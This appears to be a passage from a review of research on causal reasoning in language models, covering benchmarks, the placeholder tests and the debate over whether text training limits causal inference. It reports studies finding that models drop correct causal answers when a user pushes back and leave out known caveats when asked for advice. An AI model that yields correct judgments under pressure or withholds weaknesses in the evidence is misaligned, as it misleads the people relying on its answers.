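The order of difficulty is different on CLadder. Yu and Zhou tested five small models on it, which averaged 51 percent on observational questions, 62 percent on interventional ones and 56 percent on counterfactual ones. This doesn't contradict the ladder, which ranks questions by the information needed to answer them, so a counterfactual question can be easy once someone has supplied that information.

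Other counterfactual questions have no single right answer. Wang, Du and colleagues (August 2026) released 220 such questions in *The Illusion of What If*, including what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Of the six models they tested, GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (59.1), Gemini 3.1 Pro (56.3), DeepSeek-V4-Pro (55.1), Qwen3-Max (52.3) and GLM-5.1 (52.0).

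Half of each score is the share of causal links that the answer itself clearly supports, and the other half comes from a list of criteria for that question. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human scores, compared with 0.94 between human graders. The first half measures whether an explanation is coherent, so even an account of something impossible can score well on it. A score of 65 is also hard to judge without knowing what a well-informed person would score.

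### Finding out by experiment

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) presents the most demanding of these tests, which requires models to gather their own evidence. In its main part, a greenhouse, data centre or other system has begun to produce less, and a hidden SCM determines why. The model being tested has 15 experiments to find the cause among about 25 controls, then has to recommend a fix and explain what went wrong. A fix counts if it achieves at least 90 percent of the improvement from the best known fix.

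GPT-6 Astra gave an acceptable fix and explanation in 43 percent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4 percent. No model fixed more than 6 percent of the systems with two independent faults, or of those where a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another.

In its first run, GPT-6 Astra tested a control that acted on the cause in 94 percent of cases, and tried it in the helpful direction in 89 percent. But it found a working fix in only half. Mostly it missed a second control or the right dose, which is a failure of search more than a confusion between seeing and doing.

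A simple script fixed 51 percent of the systems, almost as many as GPT-6 Astra's 53 percent, though it was poor at explaining the fault. It ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, then tested them in experiments. This is consistent with the ladder, because the script used observational evidence to decide where to look and interventional evidence to decide what worked.

A second part of the test states the causal question in advance. Nine of 17 models scored at least 96 percent on its basic questions with at least one version of the software that ran them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost never repaired a system, was among the best on this part. GPT-6 Astra scored only 62 percent with one version, but models had just four turns to answer, so the score partly reflects how it used them. In the repair task, models normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When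 Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra its full history, its success rate rose from 41 to 56 percent.

### Caution that depends on the question

A model may be able to give several explanations for a correlation and still not mention them. Okumura tested this in June 2026 with six business scenarios, like the one about report-writing, in which the evidence was too weak to establish causation. Each scenario had two versions, a request for an academic analysis and a request for advice on a management decision. Four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered each version ten times, which gave 480 responses. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation.

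| | Academic analysis | Management advice | Share of incautious advice corrected after a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 71.4% |

For the last column, Okumura repeated the advice condition and followed each response with a request to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships".

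Nearly all the cautious advice came in one scenario, where the manager asked how to judge the case. In the other five scenarios, the manager wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, and only 1 of 200 responses was cautious.

Okumura attributes the drop to a tendency to put helpfulness ahead of caution. But the academic version also told models to examine the data in terms of causal relationships, and the follow-up prompt repeated the hint. The versions therefore differ both in whether they ask for analysis or advice and in whether they remind the model to consider causation. Either way, the models could identify the problem but usually failed to raise it. A manager may reasonably act on weak evidence when a trial would take too long, but needs to know that the evidence is weak.

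Models can also abandon a correct causal judgment under pressure. Chang and Geng challenged the answers of five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report harmful changes of answer at a rate of 30.1 percent on causal questions and 2.1 percent on mathematical ones.

### Are models more consistent than people?

Few of these tests give people and models exactly the same task. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) does, using data from 48 students. Its stories describe two independent causes of one effect. In one, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. If mobility is known to be high, learning that one cause is present should make the other less likely, which is called explaining away, but if mobility is unknown, it should make no difference.

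GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students. Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 erred in the opposite direction by treating one cause as evidence for the other. The students and all four models treated independent causes as related to some degree, and Claude 3 Opus did so the least.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026), a follow-up with more than 20 models, reports a clearer difference, with most models treating the causes as independent and explaining away more strongly than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned almost identically when random strings replaced the variable names or irrelevant text surrounded the question.

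These results don't establish that the models reasoned better. The stories give no probabilities, so there is no correct number to compare with the answers. Most models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient for the effect, while the students allowed for unstated causes. Allowing for them weakens explaining away and is often sensible outside a laboratory, but the stories include no instruction about this. All the questions were also observational and came with the causal structure, so they don't test whether anyone distinguishes seeing from doing.

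### Does training on text confine a system to the first level?

Pearl argued in 2018 that the ladder explains why machine-learning systems that learn only from associations cannot reason about new actions, experiments or causal explanations. In his view, a more sophisticated training objective makes no difference if the system still only optimises some property of the observed data. Language models learn largely by predicting text, so the argument seems to apply to them.

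But the causal hierarchy theorem concerns what data on a treatment and an outcome, such as hospital records, reveal about the treatment's effect. Texts also contain sentences such as "in a randomised trial, the drug halved the death rate", along with causal graphs, court judgments and explanations of what would have happened otherwise. Someone who has never run an experiment can learn from a textbook that smoking causes cancer, and a system that learns which sentences go together can learn this too.

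*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) accepts that language models sometimes answer causal questions correctly but denies that the models are causal. It defines a "meta SCM", a model whose variables encode causal facts about other SCMs. It conjectures that when a language model succeeds, its training text contained correlations between such facts, which the model recites like a parrot. If this is right, a model that learns from text can still answer questions at the ladder's higher levels correctly, and the dispute is about how it produces those answers.

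Training can teach language models to do more than recite causal facts. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write SCMs as computer programs, often with meaningless variable names. Running a program gives the right answer to any interventional or counterfactual question about its SCM, and they rewarded a model for matching those answers. The trained models improved on medical material they had not seen and on tests that others had built. They learned to calculate with an SCM they are given, which memorised facts would not enable them to do.

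Part of Pearl's argument still holds. If nobody has tested a new chemical and nothing is known about how it works, no amount of reading will determine its effects. This is also true for a human reader, who would likewise have to run an experiment or find a defensible assumption.

### Reasoning or recall?

A correct answer about smoking and cancer may come from memory even if the question supplies all the numbers for a calculation. Yu and Zhou tested for this by replacing the variable names in CLadder with placeholders, so that "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂. The graph, the numbers and the right answer stayed the same. The table shows the average accuracy of five small models:

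| | Original names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Interventional | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% |

Replacing words with placeholders lowered accuracy on interventional questions by 7.6 percentage points, and by more on familiar subjects, such as vaccines (21 points) and smoking (12 points). Nine larger models, with up to 671 billion parameters, lost an average of 6.7 points. Placeholders made almost no difference on CLadder questions that already used made-up words.

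This is good evidence that familiar names helped these models. Yu and Zhou also argue that the stable observational score rules out a general increase in difficulty, but the models were already guessing on observational questions, so their scores could hardly fall. Nearly all the models had downloadable weights, and they mostly had to answer without working through the calculation, so the result may not hold for the strongest models or for any model given time to reason.

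Training removes some of the dependence on names. In *Vernier* (2026), one Qwen model rose from 52 to 84 percent on counterfactual questions with placeholders and another from 57 to 91 percent, and both reached 100 percent on interventional ones. A third model did not benefit. The test had only 200 questions, all from CLadder, so the models may have learned CLadder's question style as well as the reasoning.

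Relying on recall is sometimes reasonable. A doctor who remembers the result of a good trial has better evidence than one who reasons from a handful of records. Recall becomes a problem when the current case differs from the remembered one. ACED tests this by using realistic names and units but setting what each control does at random. A model cannot work out from memory which control to change, so recall alone cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's successes there.

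### When the question supplies the hard part

Questions that include the graph and the probabilities test only the calculation. Okumura points out that CLadder doesn't test whether a model can judge if the evidence supports any causal conclusion, which is the first step in practice. A model could get every CLadder question right and still advise the manager to adopt AI because another firm's reports got quicker. ACED tests how a model chooses evidence, but it grades interventions and explanations of the fault, not claims about what would have happened to one individual.

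Counterfactual questions in prose often leave too much unspecified. In the METER passage about the heart patient, the damage would have been smaller if doctors had detected the blockage earlier and treated it. But someone who backtracks might suppose that they detected it earlier because it was more severe, in which case the damage might have been greater. A question about a world where smartphones never caught on has the same problem, because a ban, poor batteries or lack of interest would each have led to a different world. A low score may therefore mean that the model reasoned badly or that it interpreted the question differently. Test designers could reduce the ambiguity by saying what changed and what stayed the same.

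A yes-or-no test can also exclude the best answer. Suppose the risk of illness is 30 percent with an exposure and 20 percent without it, and the question is "Did the exposure probably cause this worker's illness?" The right answer is that the probability lies between 1/3 and 1, depending on how many people the exposure protects.
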